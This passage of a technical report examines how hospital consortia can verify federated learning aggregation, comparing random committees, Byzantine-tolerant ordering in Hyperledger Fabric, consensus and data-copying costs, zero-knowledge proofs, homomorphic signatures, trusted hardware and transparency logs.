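Random selection keeps attackers from choosing their seats, but it can still give them too many. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are malicious and the system draws a committee of seven, which tolerates two. The chance of drawing exactly $x$ malicious members is

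$$\frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{80}{7-x}}{\binom{100}{7}}.$$

This gives a 19.8% chance of no malicious members, 37.5% of one and 28.5% of two. The remaining 14.1% is the chance that the committee exceeds its limit, even though only a fifth of the candidates are malicious.

If the system draws a new committee every round, the risk grows with the number of rounds. The table shows the chance that at least one committee exceeds its limit.

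| Committee size | Malicious members tolerated | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 14.1% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 19 | 6 | 4.8% | 39% | 99% |
| 31 | 10 | 1.2% | 11% | 69% |
| 40 | 13 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 23% |
| 61 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three malicious members out of seven exceed the limit and can stall or split the committee, but they need five to certify a wrong average if the honest members recompute it. The chance of drawing five or more is about 0.3% per round, which gives a 28% chance of it happening at least once in 100 rounds. In designs like BFLC, where the median score decides, four are enough, and random selection would produce four or more in 2.8% of rounds.

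Running several committees at once raises the risk, just as running more rounds does. The 100 candidates could fill 14 committees of seven, and an average of two committees per draw would exceed their limit. A ring like PIRATE's would need far larger committees.

Keeping each committee for longer means fewer draws, but a bad committee also serves longer, and attackers have more time to corrupt a good one. Screening the candidates helps much more. With five malicious candidates instead of 20, a committee of seven exceeds its limit in only 0.2% of rounds, which gives an 18% chance of it happening at least once in 100 rounds.

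Onobhayedo and Oamen illustrate with a committee of seven but advise 20 to 100 nodes for real systems. As the table shows, 20 would be too few if a fifth of the candidates were malicious and the committee changed every round. For a given risk, the committee size needed levels off as the number of candidates grows, so committees make sense for networks of thousands of devices. A consortium of ten hospitals has little reason to pick a committee at random, since all ten can vote.

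### Which faults Hyperledger Fabric tolerates

A consortium can have enough honest members and still be unprotected if its software can't handle dishonest ones, as with Hyperledger Fabric before version 3.0. Fabric's early documentation listed a Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT) service as "pending" and recommended Kafka, a messaging system, for networks that didn't need to tolerate malicious servers.

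| Fabric version | Main ordering service | Tolerates malicious ordering servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Kafka | No |
| 1.4.1 to 2.5 | Raft | No |
| 3.0 and later | Raft or SmartBFT | Only with SmartBFT |

Barger, Manevich and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus Library for Hyperledger Fabric* that with Raft, the other ordering servers trust the leader's block without checking it. By default, Fabric accepts a block that carries one ordering server's signature, so a dishonest leader could sign two versions of round 12 and both would pass the signature check. In the version it sends to hospital A, C's update comes before the entry that closes the list and the average is 1.96, while in the version it sends to B, C's update comes after that entry and the average is 1.75.

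SmartBFT, the library Barger and colleagues built, requires signatures from $2t + 1$ ordering servers on every block. The servers check each transaction in the leader's block before voting. If a leader ignores a transaction, the others first forward it and later vote to replace the leader. Barger and colleagues also changed how Fabric's peers, the machines that keep the ledger and run its programs, download blocks. To prevent a single server from hiding new blocks, a peer takes full blocks from one ordering server and only the headers and signatures from the rest. If the full blocks lag behind the headers for too long, the peer switches to another server.

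Their modified version of Fabric was public by 2021, but Hyperledger Fabric's *v3.0.0 Release Notes* (2024) date the official release to 17 September 2024. Version 3.0 removed Kafka, according to Hyperledger Fabric's *Considerations for getting to v3.x*. Raft remains, and administrators have to enable the new features before they can use SmartBFT, so running version 3 doesn't guarantee protection against malicious ordering servers.

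BlockFLA, which is built on Fabric, appeared in 2020, when no official Fabric release could tolerate a malicious ordering server. However, BlockFLA's public hashes on Ethereum offered a separate way to detect altered updates. The LiteChain paper came out in 2025, so its Fabric comparison could have used an ordering service that tolerates malicious servers or one that doesn't. Anyone who relies on a Fabric experiment as evidence of Byzantine tolerance needs to know which version and ordering service it used.

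Even SmartBFT protects only the order of entries. In Fabric, selected peers run a program, such as one that averages updates, and sign the result before it goes to the ordering servers. The members set a policy for how many signatures an entry needs. If the policy requires only one, a single dishonest peer can get a false result recorded even when every ordering server follows the rules. To tolerate $t$ dishonest peers, the policy must require signatures from at least $t + 1$ peers, each under separate control.

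### What consortia have used in practice

Swarm learning, introduced in 2021, is the best-known medical use of a blockchain in shared training. Its first models were trained to detect leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19. A permissioned blockchain was used to admit members and to choose a leader for each round, which merged the members' parameters. This avoids a permanent central server, but a dishonest leader could still merge the parameters incorrectly unless other members repeated the calculation.

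Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *When Swarm Learning meets energy series data*, applied the idea to solar power, gas wells and borehole measurements. Members upload their parameters to FISCO BCOS, a permissioned blockchain, where a smart contract averages them, so other members' nodes can check the calculation. But they assume that all participants are honest and share the same interests, and they use the blockchain mainly to avoid an outside service provider and to resist outside attackers. Their results show that such a system can train useful models, but not how a dishonest member would affect it.

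In the MELLODDY consortium (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery), ten pharmaceutical companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022. The consortium used Substra, an open-source package for federated learning. Substra's orchestrator, which tracks training tasks, could run in a distributed mode on a Hyperledger Fabric network shared by the members.

Substra has since dropped its distributed mode. The code that set up the Fabric network, *hlf-k8s*, was archived on 5 February 2024 and is no longer maintained. Substra 0.34.0 was the last version to use it, and Substra's *Releases* record that the documentation for version 0.35.0 no longer mentions the distributed mode. The orchestrator's standalone mode keeps its records in an ordinary PostgreSQL database, so members have to trust whoever runs it. The notices give no reason for the change. It came seven months before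 Fabric 3.0, so the official Fabric releases available to Substra protected the ledger's ordering only against crashes. Substra's users therefore lost less protection than it might seem when it gave up the blockchain.

Few other systems appear to have reached regular use. Onobhayedo and Oamen wrote in 2025 that fewer than five blockchain systems for federated learning had progressed from proof of concept to sustained operation on a meaningful scale. They cite Ning, Zhu and colleagues' survey *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (2024) for the figure and say it reviewed 135 papers. Onobhayedo and Oamen don't name the systems alongside the figure or explain what scale they consider meaningful, so readers can't repeat the count. A survey of papers could also miss unpublished private deployments.

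"Fewer than five" is best taken as a rough impression, but the general picture of a field with many prototypes and little operating experience is still plausible. SPDL's nodes all ran on one server, PIRATE's on a mini PC, and the simulated hospitals in Tertulino and colleagues' tests on a single machine without a graphics processor. A simulation on one machine can't show whether separate organisations would keep their replicas independent for years, or whether they would expel a partner whose data they need.

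## What the consensus costs

A consortium has to find enough independent organisations to run its replicas, and also pay for the work the replicas do: exchanging votes, receiving copies of the updates, repeating each other's calculations and storing the record. Comparisons of voting protocols usually count the votes exchanged, but for a large model, copying the updates takes far more time than voting.

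### Counting the votes

When the leader is honest and no messages go missing, a PBFT decision among $n$ replicas starts with $n-1$ copies of the leader's proposal. The other $n-1$ replicas then send $n-1$ prepare messages each, and all $n$ replicas send $n-1$ commit messages each. Leaving out the participants' uploads and the final replies, the total is

$$(n-1) + (n-1)^2 + n(n-1) = 2n(n-1).$$

When every replica sends its vote to every other replica, doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of messages. HotStuff avoids this by having each replica send its vote only to the leader, which bundles $2t+1$ votes into a certificate and sends that to the others, where $t$ is the number of faulty replicas the protocol tolerates. In the basic version, the leader exchanges one message each way with every other replica in each of three voting rounds, then announces the result. With $n$ replicas,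 the total is $7(n-1)$ messages.

| Replicas | PBFT | HotStuff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 21 |
| 16 | 480 | 105 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 693 |

HotStuff is slower than PBFT because it routes messages through the leader. PBFT needs three consecutive message delays, while basic HotStuff needs seven. If a message takes 25 milliseconds to travel between hospitals, a decision takes 75 milliseconds with PBFT and 175 with HotStuff. HotStuff can overlap its decisions, so that a vote on one proposal also counts as a later-round vote on the one before. This helps a payment system with a constant stream of requests, but it does little for training, where participants can't start the next training round until the current model is final.

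HotStuff's certificates stay small only if the replicas use threshold signatures, which hide who signed. A consortium can keep the full list of signatures instead, since the extra data is manageable. With 100 replicas, a certificate holds 67 signatures of about 64 bytes each, or 4.3 kilobytes. Sending three certificates to every other replica takes a total of about 1.3 megabytes.

Another way to save messages is to let fewer replicas vote. Rangwala and colleagues write that BlockDFL's small committee reduces the message count from quadratic in the number of participants to roughly linear in the size of the committee. But the committee members still send prepare messages to each other, so the count remains quadratic in the committee's size. The saving comes from the committee being small, since a full PBFT vote takes 4,900 messages among 50 participants and only 84 among seven.

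### Copying the updates

Suppose 20 participants train a model with 100 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number. One update takes up 400 megabytes, so a round produces 8 gigabytes of updates. If the leader forwards them all to three other replicas, it sends 24 gigabytes, which takes 192 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. With fifteen other replicas, it sends 120 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes. Receiving the updates from the participants takes 64 seconds, as it would for an ordinary central server.

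The votes are tiny in comparison. If a vote takes up 200 bytes, all 19,800 messages in a group of 100 replicas add up to about 4 megabytes, a hundredth of a single update. In general, with $K$ participants, updates of $s$ bytes and votes of $v$ bytes, the ratio of copying to voting is

$$\frac{K s (n-1)}{2n(n-1)v} = \frac{K s}{2 n v}.$$

With 20 participants and 100 replicas, the votes take up more bytes than the copies of the updates only if each update is smaller than 2,000 bytes, or about 500 weights. Switching from PBFT to HotStuff therefore barely reduces traffic in a design that forwards whole updates.

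Copying time also depends on the network. Yang and colleagues, whose replicas communicate by radio, add up the delays of all eight steps in a round. Their block contains the $K$ updates and the aggregate, so with ten participants and equally fast links it takes eleven times as long to send as one update. In their formula, transmission time depends on the slowest link and not on the number of replicas. That makes sense if one radio transmission reaches every replica, but over the internet the leader has to send each replica its own copy through the same connection. Chen and colleagues' formula for LiteChain is closer to the internet case because it multiplies the size of the block and model by the number of other committee members.

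Large proposals also lengthen the delay that a faulty leader can cause. Before replacing a leader, the other replicas must wait long enough for an honest one to finish, so with sixteen replicas the timeout in this example must be longer than 16 minutes. Suppose it starts at 20 minutes and doubles after each failure. Five faulty leaders in a row, the most that a group of this size tolerates, could then cause a delay of 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 = 620 minutes, more than ten hours. If the replicas already have the updates and the proposal contains only hashes, the timeout could start at one second, and the same five leaders would cause a delay of 31 seconds. Yang and colleagues' latency formula has no term for replacing a leader, so it applies only to rounds in which the leader works correctly.

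### Ways to send less

Storing hashes on the ledger instead of updates makes the blocks small, but a replica that recomputes the average must still download all 8 gigabytes of updates, whether from the leader, the participants or shared storage. Only replicas that don't check the individual updates, such as LiteChain's committee members, can avoid downloading them.

With direct broadcast, each participant sends its update to every replica, and the leader proposes only a list of hashes. IA-CCF handles its requests this way. In the example, the hashes of 20 updates take 640 bytes. The total traffic is the same, but it is spread over the 20 participants' connections instead of the leader's alone. If every machine has a one-gigabit connection, each replica receives its 8 gigabytes in 64 seconds, the same time a central server would need, with either four or sixteen replicas.

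Sending an update to every replica works less well for participants with slow uploads. A clinic uploading at 100 megabits per second needs 32 seconds to send its update once, about two minutes to send it to four replicas, and eight and a half minutes to send it to sixteen.

Compression helps in either arrangement. In BlockDFL, by Qin and colleagues, participants send only the largest changes and add the rest to their next update. In the main experiments, they left out an average of 93.75% of the values on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. An update with 90% of its values left out is still more than a tenth of its original size, because the receiver must also know which weights the remaining values belong to. Marking each of the 100 million weights as sent or not sent takes 12.5 megabytes, and the remaining 10 million values take 40, so the update shrinks from 400 to 52.5 megabytes.

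| How the updates travel | Leader sends, 4 replicas | Leader sends, 16 replicas | Each participant sends, 4 replicas | Each participant sends, 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader forwards full updates | 24 GB | 120 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Leader forwards compressed updates | 3.2 GB | 15.8 GB | 0.05 GB | 0.05 GB |
| Participants send full updates to all replicas | 2 KB | 10 KB | 1.6 GB | 6.4 GB |
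| Participants send compressed updates to all replicas | 2 KB | 10 KB | 0.2 GB | 0.8 GB |

Direct broadcast with compression looks like the best choice for most consortia.

### Repeating the calculation and storing the results

Averaging 20 updates of 100 million weights takes 2 billion multiplications and additions, which an ordinary processor can do in a few seconds. Krum takes longer because it compares every pair of updates. With 20 participants there are 190 pairs, and with 60 there are 1,770. Every replica repeats the aggregation, so sixteen replicas use sixteen times as much computing as one server.

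The waiting time grows much less, since the replicas work in parallel. In Yang and colleagues' design, the other replicas start only after the leader has finished, so each round includes the calculation time twice. If the replicas agreed on the list of updates first, they could all start at once. Signature checks add little. By Yang and colleagues' count, each replica other than the leader makes or checks $K + 4t + 5$ signatures per round, which is 19 for ten participants and four replicas.

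Storage is a greater burden because it builds up over the rounds. If each replica keeps every update, 100 rounds take up 800 gigabytes per replica, or 3.2 terabytes for four replicas and 12.8 for sixteen. Keeping only $t+1$ copies of each update reduces these totals to 1.6 and 4.8 terabytes. The hashes for all 100 rounds take up less than 100 kilobytes, excluding signatures and other overhead.

Limits on transaction size can make it impractical to store models on a blockchain long before disks fill up. Rangwala and colleagues note that ResNet-50, a common image network, takes up about 100 megabytes, while public blockchains generally limit a transaction to some hundreds of kilobytes. A single update would have to be split into hundreds of transactions.

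Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LiFeChain*, measured how quickly a ledger grows when it stores complete models. Their system is for lifelong learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. With 20 participants and five rounds per task, the ledger exceeded 132 gigabytes by the tenth task with one training method and 211 gigabytes with another.

LiteChain's ledger of hashes is tiny by comparison. Even without periodic deletion, it would have grown to only about 2.9 megabytes after 100 rounds with 50 devices, about a third of what an ordinary ledger of hashes needed. The smaller committee therefore accounts for roughly a threefold saving in storage, and deletion accounts for the rest. Even the ordinary ledger is small enough that a hospital has little reason to delete the evidence it holds.

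### What the tests measured

The published timings come from very different settings.

| Test | Model | Voters | Participants | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Small image networks | 4 | 10 to 60 | Simulated radio links |
| BlockDFL timing test | 1.66 million weights | 4 in the main test | 20 to 60 | One PC |
| LiteChain | ResNet9, a 26.3 MB file | One per cluster | 50 to 300 | One server, with link speeds from a formula |
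| LiFeChain | Image networks | 6 | 20 to 100 | One server, with limits on speed and delay |
| IA-CCF | None (bank transactions) | 4 | Not applicable | Dedicated cluster |

Yang and colleagues placed their servers and devices at random within a circle of 100-metre radius. Rounds became shorter with more bandwidth or transmission power. They became longer with more devices, because each device got a smaller share of the bandwidth and the blocks grew. The team also trained a program to divide the bandwidth and power among the machines. Its advantage over equal and random division grew as devices were added, and it did slightly better than the best of a million random divisions. This shows that careful allocation helps on a shared radio channel, but it is little evidence about hospitals with separate internet connections.

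In Qin and colleagues' tests of BlockDFL with four aggregators and four verifiers, aggregation and verification together took less than three seconds. The time stayed about the same from 20 to 60 participants, as expected, since only the committee votes. Adding aggregators slowed verification because the verifiers had more candidates to score and usually needed more votes to find an acceptable one. Adding verifiers had less effect. But all the participants ran on one PC, so the times don't include real network delays, and a handful of verifiers is too few to show how the quadratic cost grows. Qin and colleagues also compare their result with Biscotti's reported time of over 30 seconds for a model with only 7,850 weights. The two tests used different machines, but the gap is large enough to be convincing anyway.

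When the data were spread fairly evenly, LiteChain reached 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 264 seconds with 50 devices and in 3,852 seconds, almost fifteen times as long, with 300. These times were 27% and 33% of those for BEFL, a rival design that compresses its models. With uneven data, LiteChain took 1.73 to 1.83 times as long as it did with even data. These totals combine the speed of the ledger with the speed of learning, so a breakdown of single rounds is more informative. Per round, LiteChain saved 66.7 seconds over BEFL in verifying models and 13.4 seconds in training, fetching and combining them, so its smaller committee seems to account for most of the gain.

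Chen and colleagues also encountered the copying problem in their LiteChain experiments. They limited each broadcast to 300 seconds, and the version that put whole models on the ledger couldn't deliver its blocks to every committee member in that time.

Chen and colleagues tested LiFeChain under more realistic network conditions, limiting each connection to 50 megabits per second and adding a round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds. Training took up most of each round. Filtering the updates and recording the results took 4.2 seconds per round with 20 participants and 6.9 seconds with 100 under one training method, and 5.7 and 13.4 seconds under the other. These times include committing a small block but not sending the models. At 50 megabits per second, sending one 400-megabyte update would take 64 seconds, several times longer than filtering and recording combined.

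Both LiteChain and LiFeChain ran on Hyperledger Fabric 1.4.6, so their timings don't include the time needed for Byzantine-tolerant ordering, which Fabric added in version 3.0.

IA-CCF processed 47,841 transactions per second, but these were small database operations such as changing an account balance. At that rate, 400-megabyte updates would require the system to take in 19 terabytes per second. Recording only hashes is no bottleneck, since a round with 20 participants needs about 21 entries. LiFeChain handled 1.9 to 7.3 transactions per second, which was still enough for its rounds.

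Shamis and colleagues also removed features from IA-CCF one after another to see what each one cost.

| Version of IA-CCF | Transactions per second |
|---|---|
| Complete | 47,841 |
| Without receipts | 51,209 |
| Also without checkpoints, and with a small database | 53,759 |
| Also without signed client requests | 111,926 |
| Also with MACs in place of signatures between replicas | 128,921 |
| Also without a ledger | 131,959 |
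| Also with empty requests | 299,321 |

Producing evidence reduces IA-CCF's throughput only slightly. Dropping the receipts raised throughput by 7%, and replacing the replicas' signatures with MACs raised it by 15%. Since PBFT with MACs leaves no proof after a split, a training consortium has no good reason to give up that proof for a speedup it would never notice. HotStuff processed 307,997 empty requests per second, almost the same as the most stripped-down version of IA-CCF, though with higher latency. The similar throughput is consistent with the message counts for four replicas, where routing votes through the leader saves only three of 24 messages.

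### When the delay matters

The delay matters only relative to the time participants spend training between votes. The table compares several delays with one minute and one hour of local training. The forwarding times are for the example with 100 million weights and one-gigabit connections.

| Step | Added time per round | Compared with 1 minute of training | Compared with 1 hour of training |
|---|---|---|---|
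| PBFT votes, 25 ms per message | 0.075 s | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| LiFeChain's confirmation | 4.2 to 13.4 s | 7% to 22% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Leader forwards updates to 3 replicas | 192 s | 320% | 5% |
| Leader forwards updates to 15 replicas | 960 s | 1,600% | 27% |

Hospitals that train for an hour before each vote can use almost any of these designs with four replicas without much delay. In a system that shares a gradient after every training step, as SPDL does, a step may take less than a second, so even the votes would noticeably lengthen each round, and forwarding full updates would be impractical. Participants can reduce the overhead by training for longer between votes, but their models then drift further apart, especially if their data differ. This can slow learning and make it harder for a filter to tell honest updates from harmful ones.

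For a much larger model, such as a language model with 8 billion weights, each update takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. With 20 participants, a leader would have to send a total of 960 gigabytes to three other replicas, which takes over two hours at one gigabit per second. But organisations that adapt an existing language model often train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. If the adapter has 20 million weights, the leader sends 2.4 gigabytes in about 19 seconds.

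These estimates assume steady connections that carry no other traffic. The LiteChain, LiFeChain and BlockDFL tests can't confirm them, because each ran on a single machine with much smaller models. Before choosing a design, a consortium could check the estimates by sending dummy files of the right size between its real sites for a few days, including at busy hours, and recording how long the slowest transfer takes. It could also use that figure to set the leader's timeout.

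## Checking a single server with proofs, trusted hardware or public logs

A PBFT group needs at least four organisations, each with a copy of every update, to confirm that 0.16 + 0.54 + 1.26 = 1.96. This sum has only one right answer, so if a single server could attach evidence that its answer is correct, each hospital could check that evidence itself, however many of the other parties were dishonest.

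### Proving a filtered average

Lesaignoux and colleagues describe a server that proves it filtered and averaged the updates correctly, without revealing them to whoever checks the proof. The method starts with commitments. A commitment is a published value that fixes a number without revealing it. To commit to $x$, a participant picks a random number $o$ and publishes

$$c = xG + oH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, but nobody knows a practical way to get from $xG$ back to $x$. The random $o$ hides $x$, and the participant can't later pass off a different $x$ without knowing how $G$ and $H$ are related. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so anyone can compute on hidden values to some extent.

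A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about hidden values is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the server must prove that $c$ contains 1 without revealing $o$. If $c$ contains 1, then $c - G = oH$. The server picks a random $k$ and publishes $R = kH$. It hashes $R$ with all the public information about the round to get a number $e$, and publishes $s = k + eo$. Anyone can check that $sH = R + e(c - G)$. The random $k$ keeps $o$ hidden, and a server whose commitment contained 0 could pass only by predicting the hash.

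Each round of training combines many such proofs.

1. Each participant scales its update to length 1 and commits to every weight and to the original length. It posts the signed commitments on a public bulletin board, and sends the server the update and the random numbers.
2. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction. It then computes each update's cosine similarity to this direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways.
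3. The server accepts the updates whose similarity reaches a public threshold. For each participant it commits to a 1 (accepted) or a 0 (rejected).
4. It multiplies each update by its hidden 1 or 0, restores the original length, and averages the accepted updates.
5. It publishes proofs for steps 2 to 4 and reveals the final average to the participants, who can compare it with the commitments on the board.

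The checker uses all the validly signed commitments on the board to work out what the server has to prove, so a proof that leaves out hospital C fails.

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this filter because it is cheap to prove. The median and Krum require sorting or comparing pairs of updates, which makes proofs much longer. Even the square root and division in the cosine would be awkward, so the server proves an equivalent statement. If $u_i$ is a scaled update, $v$ the sum of all the scaled updates and $\theta$ the threshold, it shows that

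$$v \cdot u_i \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (v \cdot u_i)^2 \ge \theta^2 \lVert v \rVert^2,$$

which takes only multiplication, addition and comparison.

A valid proof doesn't make the filter a good one. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C had gradients of 4, 2 and −1. Scaled to length 1, these become 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, so C's similarity is −1 and the server rejects it. The proof would be valid even though the result is 3, the plain average of 4 and 2, and the correct average, weighted by the number of scans, is 0.4. The scheme deliberately hides who was rejected and how many, so that attackers can't learn how close they can get to the threshold. But this also means that an honest hospital with unusual patients, like C, couldn't confirm that the server had rejected its update.

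Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwritten characters, tweets and artificial data, with 10% to 40% of the participants malicious. The attackers mislabelled data, copied one honest participant's update, or used one of four methods for crafting updates, most of them designed to stay close to the honest ones. None of the six attacks planted a backdoor. With the filter, accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than with plain averaging and no attack. The gap was 2.8 points for the median, 4.1 for Krum and only 1.8 for the team's earlier filter, which is impractical to prove. Restricting the filter to provable steps seems to lower accuracy by about one point on average. In the worst case, an attack by 40% of the participants cut accuracy on the artificial data from 92% to about 80%.

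The proofs take much more work than the average itself. These are estimates for a large cloud machine.

| Weights in the model | Participants | Creating the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

The checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of participants, and the sizes of the two largest proofs should too. The prototype, which ran on a much smaller machine, created and checked proofs within minutes and needed hundreds of megabytes to store them. Participants may also need to prove that they scaled their updates properly, in case one of them colludes with the server. This takes each participant another 156 seconds for a model with a million weights, and checking a thousand of these proofs takes 28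 minutes.

At the same rate of growth, checking would take about half an hour per round for the earlier example of 20 participants and 100 million weights, whereas a replica can recompute a plain average in a few seconds. Each commitment also takes up about 32 bytes, compared with four for the weight it hides, so the board would receive 64 gigabytes per round instead of 8 gigabytes of updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention more compact commitments that cover many weights at once, but using them would require publishing intermediate results such as the average before filtering.

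The proof hides the updates from the public, but the server still receives all of them in readable form, so the proof does not help a hospital that worries about the server reading its update.

The scheme also depends on the bulletin board, which must be append-only and fix one final set of inputs for each round. If the board's operator showed hospital A a list without C's commitments and showed hospital B the full list, the server could produce a valid proof for each list. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest a blockchain as the standard example of such a board, so the scheme may not remove the need for a ledger.

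### Why a plain sum is easier to check

*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks only that the server added the updates correctly. The method uses signatures that add up in the same way as the numbers they sign.

In a simplified version, the three hospitals share secret numbers that the server doesn't know. Each multiplies its contribution by 7 and adds an offset, which is 2 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. Their contributions of 0.16, 0.54 and 1.26 get the tags 3.12, 8.78 and 9.82. The server adds up the contributions to get 1.96 and the tags to get 21.72. The hospitals check that 7 × 1.96 + 8 = 21.72, where 8 is the sum of the offsets. To pass off 1.75 as the total, the server would need the tag 20.25, which it can't work out without the secrets. In the real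 scheme, each participant signs with its own private key, and anyone can check the combined signature with the public keys.

The method works with the masks described earlier, so the server never sees an individual update. For a model with a million weights, each participant needs 2.8 seconds to sign its update and about 10 milliseconds to check the result, not counting the masking. The model is split into ten columns with a signature of 0.28 kilobytes each, so a participant sends less than 3 kilobytes extra. The server takes 15 milliseconds to combine the signatures of 1,000 participants. Rounding the weights to four decimal places did not change accuracy in the paper's tests, but rounding to two cut it from 79% to 10% on CIFAR-10.

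The check takes little computation because a sum treats every update in the same way, so the signatures can be carried through each step. Signatures of this kind can't be carried through a filter, which multiplies updates by one another and then accepts or rejects each one. They also can't stop a harmful update, because the server can add it correctly like any other.

A failed check doesn't show who caused the failure. A participant could mask one update and sign another, and the combined signature would fail even though the server added everything correctly. The server couldn't detect the mismatch in advance because it can't see the masked update. Bottoni and colleagues have participants discard any round that fails, so one malicious participant could spoil every round.

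The design also needs a bulletin board for the public keys and a trusted party, which can go offline after generating the initial parameters. The participants must know whose signatures the result should contain. As long as everyone has to take part, the masks prevent the server from leaving out C. According to the paper, the design can be extended to cope with lost connections. With that extension, a server could claim that C had dropped out and return a valid signature for A and B alone, so the participants would need an agreed list of signers.

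### Running the server inside trusted hardware

Participants can check the machine that performs the calculation instead of the calculation itself. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps the rest of the computer, including its owner's operating system, from reading or changing the program and data inside. Intel, whose version is SGX, calls this area an enclave.

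Remote attestation gives participants evidence that they are dealing with a real enclave running the right program. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In the system described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the operator publishes the program for audit, together with its hash. Before sending any data, a device compares the attested hash with the published one and checks that the hardware is genuine.

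*Voltran* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) combines enclaves with a blockchain. A committee assigns participants to machines with SGX. Each participant checks its assigned enclave through attestation, agrees on a secret key with it, and sends it encrypted weights. The enclave decrypts and combines the weights, encrypts the result for the participants, and signs it. A smart contract checks the signature and stores the encrypted model on the chain.

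The updates are unencrypted inside the enclave, so any aggregation rule will work, including Krum. Aggregation is also much faster than with cryptography that computes on hidden updates. It took 10 seconds for an image model with 500 registered participants, a tenth of whom took part in each round, compared with 2,039 seconds for a method based on secret sharing. The enclave is still slower than an ordinary server. Aggregation for a language model with 97.5 million weights and 100 registered participants took 8.6 seconds instead of 1.9, with almost the same accuracy. Many SGX processors protect only 128 or 256 megabytes of memory, so Voltran can split a large model among several enclaves.

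Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it received every update. The machine's owner controls the network connection and can withhold C's update. The program could refuse to average until all the listed updates arrive, but the owner could then halt the round by withholding one.

The guarantee also depends on the manufacturer. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can attest to a program that never ran, so a false 1.75 would come with a valid attestation. Wang and colleagues assume that SGX is secure and say they did not design Voltran to withstand side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory access. They also assume that the blockchain and the committee are honest. The committee creates the keys that enclaves use to sign results, so a dishonest committee could sign a false aggregate itself. The smart contract checks only the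 signature, so it would accept that aggregate. Their prototype ran on Hyperledger Fabric 2.4.6, and official releases of that generation couldn't tolerate a malicious ordering server either.

### Google's combination of hardware and a public log

Google uses trusted hardware to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, with a public log instead of a consortium's blockchain. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the version now in use.

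1. Google publishes an access policy in the log. The policy contains the complete training program and the hashes of the software that will run it. The log also lists the software of a key service, which itself runs in trusted hardware.
2. A phone checks that both entries are in the log, encrypts its data with a key from the key service, and uploads the result.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to machines whose attestation matches the policy.
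4. Those machines train the model and release only the results that the program allows, with noise added for differential privacy.

The phones upload encrypted training data, not model updates, so this is federated learning only in a broad sense. In Google's previous system, phones computed gradients, and their owners could not verify what the server did with those gradients. According to Daly and colleagues, the new system trains Gboard's models faster and to higher accuracy, with stronger privacy guarantees that outsiders can check.

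The key service replicates its records across several machines using Raft, which does not protect against malicious replicas. This is reasonable because attestation is supposed to ensure that every machine runs the published code. The hardware thus provides the protection that PBFT gets from extra replicas, but a single flaw in the processors could compromise all the machines at once.

The records stop Google from rerunning a program to learn more than it should. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from any state saved in rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the model for round 200 again with different noise. Comparing the two releases could reveal more about the data.

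Eichner and colleagues argue that users' privacy is safe if either the hardware works as claimed or nobody running the system exploits its failure. They leave out attacks by people with physical access to the machines, side-channel attacks and processor flaws. These gaps matter more in a consortium, where the machine may be in a competitor's server room. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) adds that the policies must stay simple enough for outside researchers to understand, which gets harder as training spreads over more machines.

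Google has also used related systems to collect statistics. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes one that finds new words typed in Gboard, and its *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a later one in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. Its *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes adding secure aggregation to the hardware, which should leave some protection if the hardware fails.

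### What a public log can and can't do

Such a log, usually called a transparency log, keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, and its operator signs each new root. A reader can check that an entry is under the root and that the new root extends the old one. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that some attacks by the operator go unnoticed unless other parties help. For example, the operator could equivocate by showing hospitals A and B different versions of the log, each of which passes every check one hospital can make alone.

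The hospitals can expose and prove this by comparing signed roots. They can also rely on witnesses, which are independent machines that sign a root only if it extends the last one they signed. If hospitals accept only roots signed by three of four witnesses, the operator needs two dishonest witnesses to maintain two versions. A quorum certificate in PBFT uses the same arithmetic, but witnesses do far less work than PBFT replicas because they sign a short hash and never see an update.

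Some systems avoid witnesses by running the log in trusted hardware, as Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework does. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* notes that any log protects only what is recorded in it. A consortium could record the hashes of updates and models in a log, but the log doesn't check whether 1.75 is the right average. It also can't replace an operator who goes offline or refuses to accept C's entries.

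### Letting participants check one another

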